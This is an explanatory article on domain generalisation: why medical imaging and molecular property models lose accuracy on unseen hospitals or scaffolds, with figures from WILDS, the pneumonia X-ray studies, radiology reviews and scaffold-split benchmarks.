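# Domain generalisation in medical imaging, molecular prediction and other fields: why models fail on unseen distributions

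## What does domain generalisation ask of a model?

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it was not trained on. For example, a laboratory might collect microscope slides of tissue from three hospitals, have pathologists mark which patches of each slide contain tumour, and train a classifier on the patches. A fourth hospital then wants to use the classifier. Its stain is a slightly different pink, its scanner is another make and its patients are older. The classifier has to work there even though the laboratory had no slides from that hospital to train on. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses a similar real case as its running example, the Camelyon17 slides, which come from several hospitals.

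Each input x (a patch) has a label y (tumour or no tumour). A distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of input and label, so it determines how often pale patches occur, how often tumours occur, and how often a patch with a given appearance contains a tumour. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as one such distribution. Each hospital, each scanner and each family of molecules in a chemical data set is then a domain. Many papers call a domain an "environment". Source domains supply the training data, and the model is tested or used on target domains.

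A predictor f turns an input into a guess, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the guess, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of f in domain e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from Pₑ(X, Y)

With the 0/1 loss, this is the error rate. We can't compute it exactly because we have only a sample from the distribution. Ordinary training therefore picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the sample, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses ERM as the baseline for every specialised method. Given patches from three hospitals, ERM pools them and ignores which hospital each one came from.

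The usual check on such a model is to set aside a random fifth of the patches before training and measure the error on them. These held-out patches come from the same mixture of three hospitals as the training patches (they are in-distribution), so the error on them estimates the risk on that mixture. A larger held-out set from these hospitals would make the estimate more precise, but it would not reveal the risk at the fourth hospital, where the patches are out-of-distribution (OOD). To learn about the risk at new hospitals, the laboratory has to hold out a whole hospital.

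Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe two practical problems that make matters worse. Developers reuse the same test set over many rounds of work, so information about it leaks into the model and gradually inflates the reported score. Images at the new site also arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so a drop in performance there is difficult or impossible to detect.

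### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored into the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y | X). It can also be factored into the frequency of each label, P(Y), and the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y). The standard names for differences between domains depend on which of these factors changes.

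**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. The usual medical example is a change of scanner, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) identifies differences between manufacturers and acquisition protocols as a common cause. In chemistry, a model might be trained to predict solubility on molecules built from a few scaffolds (core ring structures) and then applied to molecules with a scaffold that was absent from training. The physics that links structure to solubility is the same for the new molecules.

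Muandet and colleagues explain why models often fail to carry a learned relation over to new inputs. A model that has learned the true relation should be able to apply it anywhere, but a learning algorithm that doesn't capture it perfectly produces only an approximation, whose accuracy depends on where the inputs fall. The approximation may be excellent on the pinks of three hospitals and poor on the pink of the fourth.

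**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, tumours look the same but become rarer or more common. In medicine this is usually called prevalence shift. Suppose a detector catches 90% of patients with a tumour and correctly clears 95% of those without. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have a tumour, about 95% of the patients it flags have one, but in a screening programme where 5% of patients have a tumour, this falls to slightly under half. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5% to nearly 95%, because most patients in the screening programme are healthy and the detector is more accurate on healthy patients.

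The AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), does not change under pure label shift, because it depends only on what each class looks like. A detector's AUC can therefore stay the same while its alarms become much less trustworthy. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that the common rule of choosing the class with the highest score is also highly sensitive to prevalence, and concludes that models need recalibration after such a shift. The same shift occurs in molecular prediction when a toxicity model is trained on a set that is half toxic and then run on a library in which one compound in a hundred is toxic, provided the toxic compounds are of the same kind in both.

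**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input can have a different label. Two hospitals may label borderline lesions differently, or a new guideline may change the criteria. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on tumour outlines drawn by radiologists learns to reproduce their way of outlining, which may not match the true anatomy. The relation between image and outline therefore changes at a hospital where radiologists outline tumours differently. In chemistry, the same compound can count as active in one laboratory's assay and inactive in another's if the conditions or the cut-off differ.

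Robey and colleagues also count spurious correlations as concept shift. If a hospital scans its suspected cancers on one machine and its routine cases on another, traces of the machine in the image predict the label at that hospital but may not do so elsewhere. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in new domains is called a shortcut.

Moving a model from one site to another tends to involve several of these changes at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The images differ in quality, and the difference in patients' ages changes both how brains look and how common each type of tumour is. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) list as an unresolved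 problem that imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease distributions can all change together. Without labels from the new site, it may be hard to tell which change has happened. If the detector flags tumours less often at the fourth hospital, tumours may be rarer there, or the stain may be causing the model to miss them.

### The average case and the worst case

Let E_all be the set of all domains the model might be applied to. For the tumour detector, Robey and colleagues take E_all to be the set of all possible hospitals. The training domains, E_train, are a finite subset of E_all, and each provides a labelled sample. The task is to use those samples to find a predictor that does well across the whole of E_all.

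"Does well across" can mean two different things. The average-case objective assumes some probability distribution Q over domains and asks for a low mean risk:

minimise over f: the mean of Rₑ(f), with e drawn from Q

The worst-case objective asks for a low risk in the least favourable domain:

minimise over f: the maximum of Rₑ(f), over every e in E_all

Average-case and worst-case objectives can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose two detectors are tested at ten hospitals. Detector A errs on 2% of patches at nine of them and on 40% at the tenth, for a mean of 5.8%. Detector B errs on 8% at every hospital. A is better on average, but B is better in the worst case. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) criticise both objectives. They argue that a model with a good average can still do very poorly on large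 groups of domains, while optimising for the worst case produces overly cautious models that guard against outcomes unlikely in practice. As a compromise, they propose minimising a quantile of the risk.

The average case is the more tractable of the two, but it requires many training domains. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, on the gap between the risk measured in training and the mean risk over new domains. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training domains, and does not depend on the number of examples in each domain. A laboratory with data from three hospitals would therefore need twelve to halve the bound; more slides from the same three would not reduce it. The bound is an upper limit, so a model may do better. It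 also assumes that the training hospitals are drawn independently from the same Q as future ones, which may well not be true of three large teaching hospitals.

The worst case is more fundamentally difficult because it has no useful solution without some restriction on how domains may differ. Suppose E_all contains two hospitals with identical images but opposite labels, so every image labelled tumour at one is labelled healthy at the other. Under the 0/1 loss, any predictor's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1, so its worst-case risk is at least 1/2. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2, and no amount of training data can lower it.

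Real hospitals do not swap their labels, but ruling that out is already an assumption. Fixing the relation between image and label is not enough either. If the mix of images can still change freely, then for any imperfect predictor there is a possible domain made up entirely of images it gets wrong. Castro and colleagues call learning "arguably pointless" when the mismatch between training and use is unconstrained.

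So something has to stay the same across domains, and someone has to decide in advance what it is. The general word for such a property is invariance, whether it is a feature, a predictor or a risk that stays put. Several restrictions are in use:

- Every new domain is a mixture of the training domains. The risk on a mixture is the same mixture of the individual risks, so the worst new domain can be no worse than the worst training domain, and the laboratory can estimate that one.
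- Domains differ only by a transformation of the input, such as a change of stain, which leaves the label alone. Robey and colleagues build their theory on this.
- The causal mechanism that produces the label is fixed, while anything else may change.

The mixture assumption gives the strongest guarantee but is probably the least plausible for hospitals, since a new scanner does not produce a blend of the old scanners' images. The other two are more plausible, but data from the three training hospitals cannot confirm that either will hold at a fourth. Eastwood and colleagues say that structural assumptions in general are often difficult to justify and impossible to test.

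The lack of target data also complicates model selection, which is the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and of the checkpoint at which to stop training. Developers normally make this choice using held-out data that resemble the test data, but in domain generalisation they have none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm without a rule for model selection is incomplete.

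### How the neighbouring problems differ

Several other problems also involve more than one distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish them by the data each allows a model to use. In the table, hospitals A, B and C are the sources and D is the new hospital.

| Setting | Data available in training | Where the model must work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled slides from A | A |
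| Multi-task learning | Labelled slides from A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Transfer learning | Data from A, B and C, often for another task, plus labelled slides from D | D |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled slides from A, B and C, plus unlabelled slides from D | D |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled slides from A, B and C | D |
| Single-source domain generalisation | Labelled slides from A | D |

Transfer learning now usually means pretraining a model on one task and fine-tuning it on another. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) points out that fine-tuning needs access to the target domain. Domain adaptation needs less from the target, usually a batch of unlabelled images, which any hospital with a scanner could provide. But Muandet and colleagues observe that someone has to repeat the adaptation for every new target, and that this delay matters in diagnosis. Domain generalisation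 produces a single predictor that can be used on new targets without adapting it first.

Blanchard and colleagues show that even the best predictor under the average-case objective will typically have a higher expected loss at a given hospital than the best predictor made for that hospital alone. Some methods fall between these two approaches and adjust to unlabelled target data only when the model is used. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places test-time adaptation in this group.

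The last row of the table, in which the model learns from only one source domain, is the hardest variant. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) defines the objective as the expected risk over a set of unknown target domains, which is the average case again. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the smaller variability of the data.

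A model trained on slides from hospitals A and B can in principle learn that the shade of pink changes between the two while the shape of tumour nuclei does not, and rely on the shape. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) gives this as the reason for using several domains, which let a model discover patterns that are stable across them. With slides from A alone, shade and shape are equally constant, and the data don't show which would change at another hospital. Someone who knows that stains vary has to supply that information. Medical projects often have this problem because they start from a single hospital's archive.

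### Where the problem came from

The field began in 2011 with *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott considered flow cytometry, a technique that measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose a disease such as leukaemia, someone has to pick out the relevant cells by hand on a series of scatter plots. The distribution of cells differs from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain, and a laboratory's archive of hand-sorted samples is a set of source domains.

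They had samples from 35 healthy people, in which the share of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) ranged from 10% to 40%. They trained on ten people and tested on the other 25. Their classifier took the new person's whole unlabelled sample as an extra input, so its decisions could depend on how that person's cells were distributed, without any retraining. It misclassified 2.29% of cells in the test group. An ordinary classifier trained on the ten pooled samples, which is effectively ERM, misclassified 2.32%. A gap of 0.03 percentage points on one small data set is weak evidence that the method helps. The paper's main contribution was to state the problem and develop theory for it.

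Two years later, Muandet and colleagues coined the term "domain generalisation", according to Blanchard and colleagues. Muandet and colleagues kept the blood-cell example and the aim of making predictions for new patients without retraining. They proposed transforming the data to make the training domains as similar as possible while preserving the relationship between input and label.

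## How much accuracy do medical imaging models lose at a new hospital?

Most medical imaging models do worse at a hospital that supplied none of their training data. In published radiology studies, the typical loss is a few hundredths of AUC, but about a quarter of the models lose 0.10 or more, and a few improve. These figures compare each model's score on data from its original source with its score on data from a new one, which can overstate or understate the loss.

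### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the new data

Suppose the laboratory with slides from hospitals A, B and C tests its tumour detector on held-out patches from those hospitals, then on patches from hospital D, and calculates the difference between the two scores. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) point out in *WILDS*, their benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, that this difference can come from the shift but also from the difficulty of D's slides. D's slides may be harder, perhaps because the tumours there are smaller or the scans blurrier. If they are harder, even a detector trained at D would score lower at D than the first detector scores at A, B and C.

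A little algebra separates the two. Write acc(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on source data S and tested on target data T. Then:

acc(S→S) − acc(S→T) = [acc(S→S) − acc(T→T)] + [acc(T→T) − acc(S→T)]

The left side is the usual comparison. The first bracket on the right compares two models, each tested on its home data, so it reflects how hard the two datasets are. The second bracket measures the loss caused by the shift, by comparing a model trained on the target data with one trained elsewhere, both tested on the target data. If D's slides are easier than the others, the first bracket is negative and the usual comparison hides part of that loss.

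Computing the second bracket fairly requires a labelled training set from D as large as the one from A, B and C, and a laboratory with that much data would have little need for domain generalisation. Koh and colleagues could not do it for any of their ten datasets. Where the data allow, they instead move some labelled examples from D into the training set, train on the mixture and test on the rest of D. Because the mixed model has to fit all four hospitals, it may do less well at D than a model trained only on D, which would make the estimated loss too low. But if the mixed model does well at all four hospitals, a single model can handle them all, so the task is at least possible.

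The table lists the main options. Each one takes a reference score and subtracts the score that a model trained on A, B and C gets at D.

| Comparison | Reference model trained on | Reference score measured on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | A, B, C | A, B, C | Mixes the shift with the difficulty of D |
| Test-to-test | D | D | Needs a large labelled set from D |
| Mixed-to-test | A, B, C and part of D | The rest of D | May underestimate the loss |
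| Random split | A random sample of all four | The remainder of all four | Does not test on D alone |

Train-to-train evaluation, which tests a model on held-out data from its training domains, works reasonably well as a baseline when there are hundreds of domains and the test domains are chosen at random, because the training and test domains are then about equally hard on average. Medical datasets with three or five hospitals have too few domains to assume this.

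The choice of comparison can change whether a performance gap looks like a distribution shift. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and found that a model's performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. The disparities did not shrink when they trained models specifically on the groups and places with the worst results. They concluded that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out of the benchmark.

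### Camelyon17: tumour patches from five hospitals

The medical imaging dataset in WILDS is Camelyon17-WILDS, which is similar to the example of the three hospitals and the fourth. Its slides show sections of lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Five hospitals each contributed ten slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into 455,954 patches of 96 × 96 pixels and labelled a patch as tumour if its central 32 × 32 region contained at least one pixel of tumour. They balanced the two classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

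They then trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from random weights by ERM on about 302,000 patches from three of the hospitals. They used data from the fourth hospital for model selection and from the fifth for the final test, and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds.

| Test patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches from the three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
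| Fourth hospital, used for model selection | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital, used for the final test | 70.3% | 6.4 |

The gap between the first row and the last is 22.9 percentage points. The error rate rises from 6.8% to 29.7%, more than fourfold.

Staining probably accounts for most of the difference between the hospitals. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the batch of dye, the time the tissue spends in it, the thickness of the section and the scanner. Pathologists adjust to these differences easily, but a network trained on slides from three hospitals may not. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the primary source of variation in these slides. In that work, training with artificially varied stains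 closed the accuracy gap on a similar dataset. Hospitals can also differ in their patients' ages, severity of illness and cancer subtypes.

However, the 93.2% accuracy is a generous baseline because the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues cut patches at steps of 32 pixels, so two neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area. A model can score well partly because it was trained on other patches from the same slide. Some of the 22.9-point drop would therefore probably occur even on new slides from the same three hospitals.

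The mixed-to-test comparison gives a firmer figure. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The added slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the hospital's total and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. A model of the same design can therefore do much better on the fifth hospital's slides, and by this measure the shift lowers accuracy by about 12 points. This difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points because the ten runs vary so much. Koh and colleagues also think that 82.9% underestimates what a model could reach with more slides from the hospital. The true loss from the shift is probably between 12 and 23 points.

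The measured loss also depends on which hospital is used for testing. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the final test because its patches looked the most different from the others. The same models lost only 8.3 points at the fourth hospital, though this somewhat understates the loss because the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy there peaked. A developer who had tested only at the fourth hospital would have greatly underestimated the loss at the fifth. Koh and colleagues conclude that testing at a single outside hospital may not be enough.

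Accuracy also depends on the random seed. Some of the ten runs did well at both the training hospitals and the fifth hospital, but the training and validation data were not enough to identify those runs.

Another reason not to treat the 22.9-point drop as typical is that WILDS only included datasets with large drops in performance. Koh and colleagues rejected several real shifts because performance did not fall enough. These included shifts between product categories in Amazon reviews and between users in Yelp reviews, many of which caused only modest drops. In medicine, they note that several earlier studies had found relatively small differences in algorithm performance across demographic groups. Camelyon17-WILDS shows that ordinary differences between real hospitals can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but finding out how often this happens requires studies that did not select for large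 drops.

### Pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained on one hospital system's X-rays works on another's. They believed nobody had yet checked this in radiology. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the X-rays from NIH, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

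They took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these two sites for testing. The Indiana X-rays served only as an external test. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
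| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each row gives the usual comparison for one model. The NIH model lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai and the Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 at NIH, and both losses were statistically significant. The same two models lost 0.025 and 0.046 in Indiana, and neither loss was statistically significant. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals there extend about 0.08 in each direction. They include both no loss and a loss of more than 0.10.

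The columns let us compare the two models on the same X-rays, which Zech and colleagues did not do. On NIH's X-rays, the NIH model scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai model 0.717, a loss of 0.033 from training at the other site. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the corresponding loss was 0.107. The NIH model therefore loses far more by this measure, whereas the Mount Sinai model loses more by the usual one, which compares each model's scores at the two sites. The two measures may disagree because pneumonia is easier to detect in Mount Sinai's X-rays, which would raise any model's score there. The same-X-ray comparison isn't perfectly fair either, since Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many positive cases to train on (14,515 against 1,353), and the NIH model may have done poorly there partly because it had fewer examples.

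The largest loss that Zech and colleagues report disappears when the hospitals used for training are tested separately. The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on a combined test set from the two sites and 0.815 in Indiana, but it scored only 0.733 on NIH's X-rays alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's. The combined score is higher than both because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. If one picks a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, the first almost always comes from Mount Sinai and the second usually comes from NIH, so a model can rank the pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

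To test this directly, they assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. When both sites had a prevalence of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The apparent loss grew from 0.007 to 0.258, mostly because a shortcut had inflated the starting score.

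A small loss in AUC can still be a serious problem in use. Zech and colleagues imagined a screening programme and set the alarm threshold so that each model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, the model trained there correctly cleared 43% of the X-rays without pneumonia. In Indiana it cleared 9%, so it would have sent nearly everyone for a second look. The Indiana figure is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases, so the threshold depends on the one or two that are hardest to detect. But the test also favoured the models, because the researchers reset the threshold with labelled data from each test site, which a new hospital would not normally have.

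The models' predicted probabilities transferred very badly. A plot of observed against predicted risk should have a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

The sites differ partly in how their X-rays were labelled. For Mount Sinai, software marked an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two datasets used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from portable machines at the bedsides of patients too unstable to move, whereas Indiana's were all from outpatients. The sites therefore differed in prevalence, image quality and the definition of "pneumonia" all at once.

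Results for retinal photographs also vary between sites. Zech and colleagues cite a large study by Ting and colleagues, who trained networks to identify eye disease and tested them on data from several outside hospital systems. The AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, and the networks agreed with human experts on 65.8% to 91.2% of images.

### How common large losses are

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is the best available survey of radiology. It covers 83 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested a total of 86 diagnostic algorithms on external data as well as on data from the original source. Performance fell on the external data for 70 of the algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, such as the AUC, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

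Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, 3.5% gained between 0.05 and 0.10, and one algorithm (1.1%) gained more than 0.10. The median loss was therefore probably just under 0.05.

Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger loss of accuracy and found none, possibly because the studies were so varied. Ridley notes that nearly half of the algorithms dealt with the chest and nearly three-quarters used X-rays or CT, but the rest were spread over many body parts, and disease prevalence varied widely. The external datasets were also significantly smaller than the development datasets. Small test sets produce noisy scores, so some of the large losses and some of the gains are probably due to chance.

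All of these numbers come from comparing a model's score on internal data with its score on external data, which mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two datasets. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes a case in which the external dataset was a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. A model could lose some of its skill on the new images and still score well because they were easy. Yu and colleagues advise caution about algorithms that score higher on external data, since the external dataset may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training. They also list publication bias as a possible limitation. If researchers are reluctant to publish models that fail external tests, the true losses are larger than the published ones.

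*Radiology artificial intelligence*, an earlier and broader review, reports a similar average. It covers 535 articles on deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019, most commonly on segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion in an image). Only 77 of the studies allowed a direct comparison between original and external data. Performance fell by 6% on average in those studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% fall.

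In other words, only about one study in seven made it possible to calculate a loss. Two other reviews found even lower proportions. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, a review of models that detect a common skin cancer in magnified photographs, found 15 studies, only one of which had an external test set, of 200 patients or images. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* covered 13 studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography. Eight reported results on external data and six on internal data, but only one reported both. For most published medical imaging models, nobody has reported how much accuracy they lose at another hospital.

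### More recent models and a commercial product

Models have changed since Yu and colleagues ended their search in April 2021, and two newer reviews give some idea of whether losses have changed too. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell by 10–25% when models were tested on populations they had not seen, well above the 6% in the older review. But Musa and colleagues drew this figure from 50 studies selected for explicitly addressing shifts between populations, and researchers who write about such shifts tend to work on cases where the shift does damage. WILDS has the same selection effect. The 10–25% range therefore describes known problem cases and should not be applied to an arbitrary new model. The review also found that evaluation practices were inconsistent and that few studies used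 standardised external test sets.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed diagnostic studies published between January 2022 and June 2025 that reported results on both internal and external data. Of 342 records, only six studies met the criteria. The table gives one result from each.

| Task | Measure | Internal data | External data |
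|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Classification of nasopharyngeal MRI | AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bone metastases, CT | Balanced accuracy | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| Neck fractures, CT | Specificity | 94% | 70% |

The prostate model is the most relevant to hospitals today because it is a commercial product with the CE mark that medical devices need to be sold in the European Union. Its AUC fell by 0.04. At its operating threshold, it detected 95% of significant cancers on external data, down from 96%, and correctly cleared 67% of the other patients, down from 68%. Suleman and colleagues attribute the small drop partly to the data coming from several centres. They give the same explanation for the bone metastasis model, whose overall accuracy fell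 only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

The neck fracture model did badly on external patients. It caught about the same share of fractures as before (86% against 85%), but its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. False alarms therefore rose from 6 to 30 in every hundred such patients. The external patients were older people with injuries, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may have confused the model. They describe comparing 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. With only 50 patients in the group without fractures, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 81%, which is still far below 94%.

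The multiple sclerosis model in the table was trained partly on artificial lesions produced by a generative network. Without them, the AUC on external data was 0.836 instead of 0.933.

Suleman and colleagues put the median fall in AUC at about 0.03, which is smaller than the median of just under 0.05 implied by the older survey. But only four of the six studies reported an AUC on both kinds of data, and four algorithms are far too few to establish that losses have shrunk. The review also contains errors, such as a table entry that lists the model for nasopharyngeal MRI as a detector of prostate cancer. It includes only one commercial product, whereas Suleman and colleagues cite a count of 691 devices based on AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by late 2023, most of them for radiology. All six evaluations were retrospective, so none measured how a model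 performed in day-to-day use at a new hospital.

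## How much accuracy do models lose on unfamiliar molecules and in other fields?

In drug discovery, the most interesting molecules are usually ones that nobody has measured yet, so a model has to work on unfamiliar molecules to be of much use. Its error on them can barely increase or grow several-fold, depending on the property being predicted and on how researchers define unfamiliar molecules.

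Models that predict molecular properties usually take a molecular graph as input, in which each node is an atom and each edge is a chemical bond. They predict either a numerical property, such as solubility in water, or the result of an assay, a laboratory test of whether a compound has some biological effect. Chemists use these models for virtual screening, in which the model scores a large library of compounds and the chemists test only those with the best scores.

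### Scaffolds and scaffold splits

The standard way to find a molecule's scaffold, the Bemis-Murcko method, is to delete every side chain and keep the rings and any atoms that link them. Benzoic acid is a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached, so its scaffold is the bare ring, benzene. Niacin (vitamin B3) has the same acid group on a ring of five carbons and one nitrogen, so its scaffold is pyridine. Aspirin has two groups on its carbon ring, but deleting both leaves benzene, so it has the same scaffold as benzoic acid.

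A random split assigns each molecule to the training or test set by chance. If aspirin is in the training set and benzoic acid is in the test set, a model may do well on benzoic acid because it was trained on a close relative. A scaffold split assigns whole scaffold groups, so aspirin and benzoic acid stay together. Each scaffold is a domain, and every domain in the test set is new to the model.

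### The loss on new scaffolds

The molecular dataset in WILDS, OGB-MolPCBA, contains 437,929 molecules and results from 128 assays, though not every molecule has a result for every assay. Koh and colleagues trained on the 44,930 largest scaffold groups, which average 7.8 molecules each, and tested on 43,793 molecules, each with its own scaffold.

Only 1.4% of the assay results are positive, so a model that always predicts "inactive" would be right more than 98% of the time. Koh and colleagues therefore use average precision. For one assay, they rank the test molecules by the model's score. For each active molecule, they calculate the share of active molecules among those ranked at or above it, and the average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of positives, here about 1.4%.

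A graph neural network trained by ERM reached an average precision of 34.4% on a random split and 27.2% on the scaffold split, a loss of 7.2 points, or about a fifth of the score. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but Koh and colleagues think the comparison probably understates the loss, because many molecules in the random test set also have scaffolds absent from training. At least a tenth of the molecules in the dataset are the only ones with their scaffold, so when one of them is in the test set, its scaffold is new to the model however the data are split.

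This problem is worse in small datasets. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) uses 2,039 molecules to predict which compounds can pass from the blood into the brain. These molecules have 1,102 scaffolds, 843 of which occur only once. Because about 41% of the molecules have a unique scaffold, even a random split largely tests the model on new scaffolds. If a model scores about the same on the random and scaffold splits of such a dataset, the splits may just be similar.

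The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on which property is being predicted. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) gives results for three standard datasets. The models in the table received only a fingerprint of each molecule, a list of bits that record which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains. Errors are root-mean-square errors averaged over three runs.

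| Property | Error, random split | Error, scaffold split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 1.083 | 1.492 | 38% |
| Free energy of dissolving in water | 1.701 | 3.107 | 83% |
| Lipophilicity (preference for oil over water) | 0.881 | 0.914 | 4% |

According to the paper, models lose little accuracy on lipophilicity because this property depends mainly on local groups of atoms. An acid group makes a molecule less oily on almost any scaffold, so a model trained on some scaffolds can apply the same relation to others.

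The loss also depends on the type of model. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, the AUC of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell only from 0.854 to 0.832 on a scaffold split, while neural networks lost more on the paper's own measure. *WelQrate* (2024), a drug-discovery benchmark, found that every model did worse on new scaffolds and that the advantage of elaborate graph networks tended to disappear. A simple model that used descriptors designed by chemists still performed well. *WelQrate* suggests that overfitting may be the reason but did not test this.

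More training data helps, but slowly. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, trained a network called GEM to predict melting points and tested it on 175,000 molecules with new scaffolds. Increasing the training set from 500 to 100,000 molecules cut its error by a quarter, from 51.4 to 38.3 degrees.

### Are scaffold splits hard enough?

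A scaffold split can put niacin in the training set and benzoic acid in the test set because their scaffolds, pyridine and benzene, are different, even though the two molecules differ at only one position in the ring. In *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024) found that benzene and pyridine were the two most common scaffolds among 48,416 molecules tested on one cancer cell line. They argue that the test molecules in a scaffold split are far more similar to the training molecules than the compounds in a real screening library would be.

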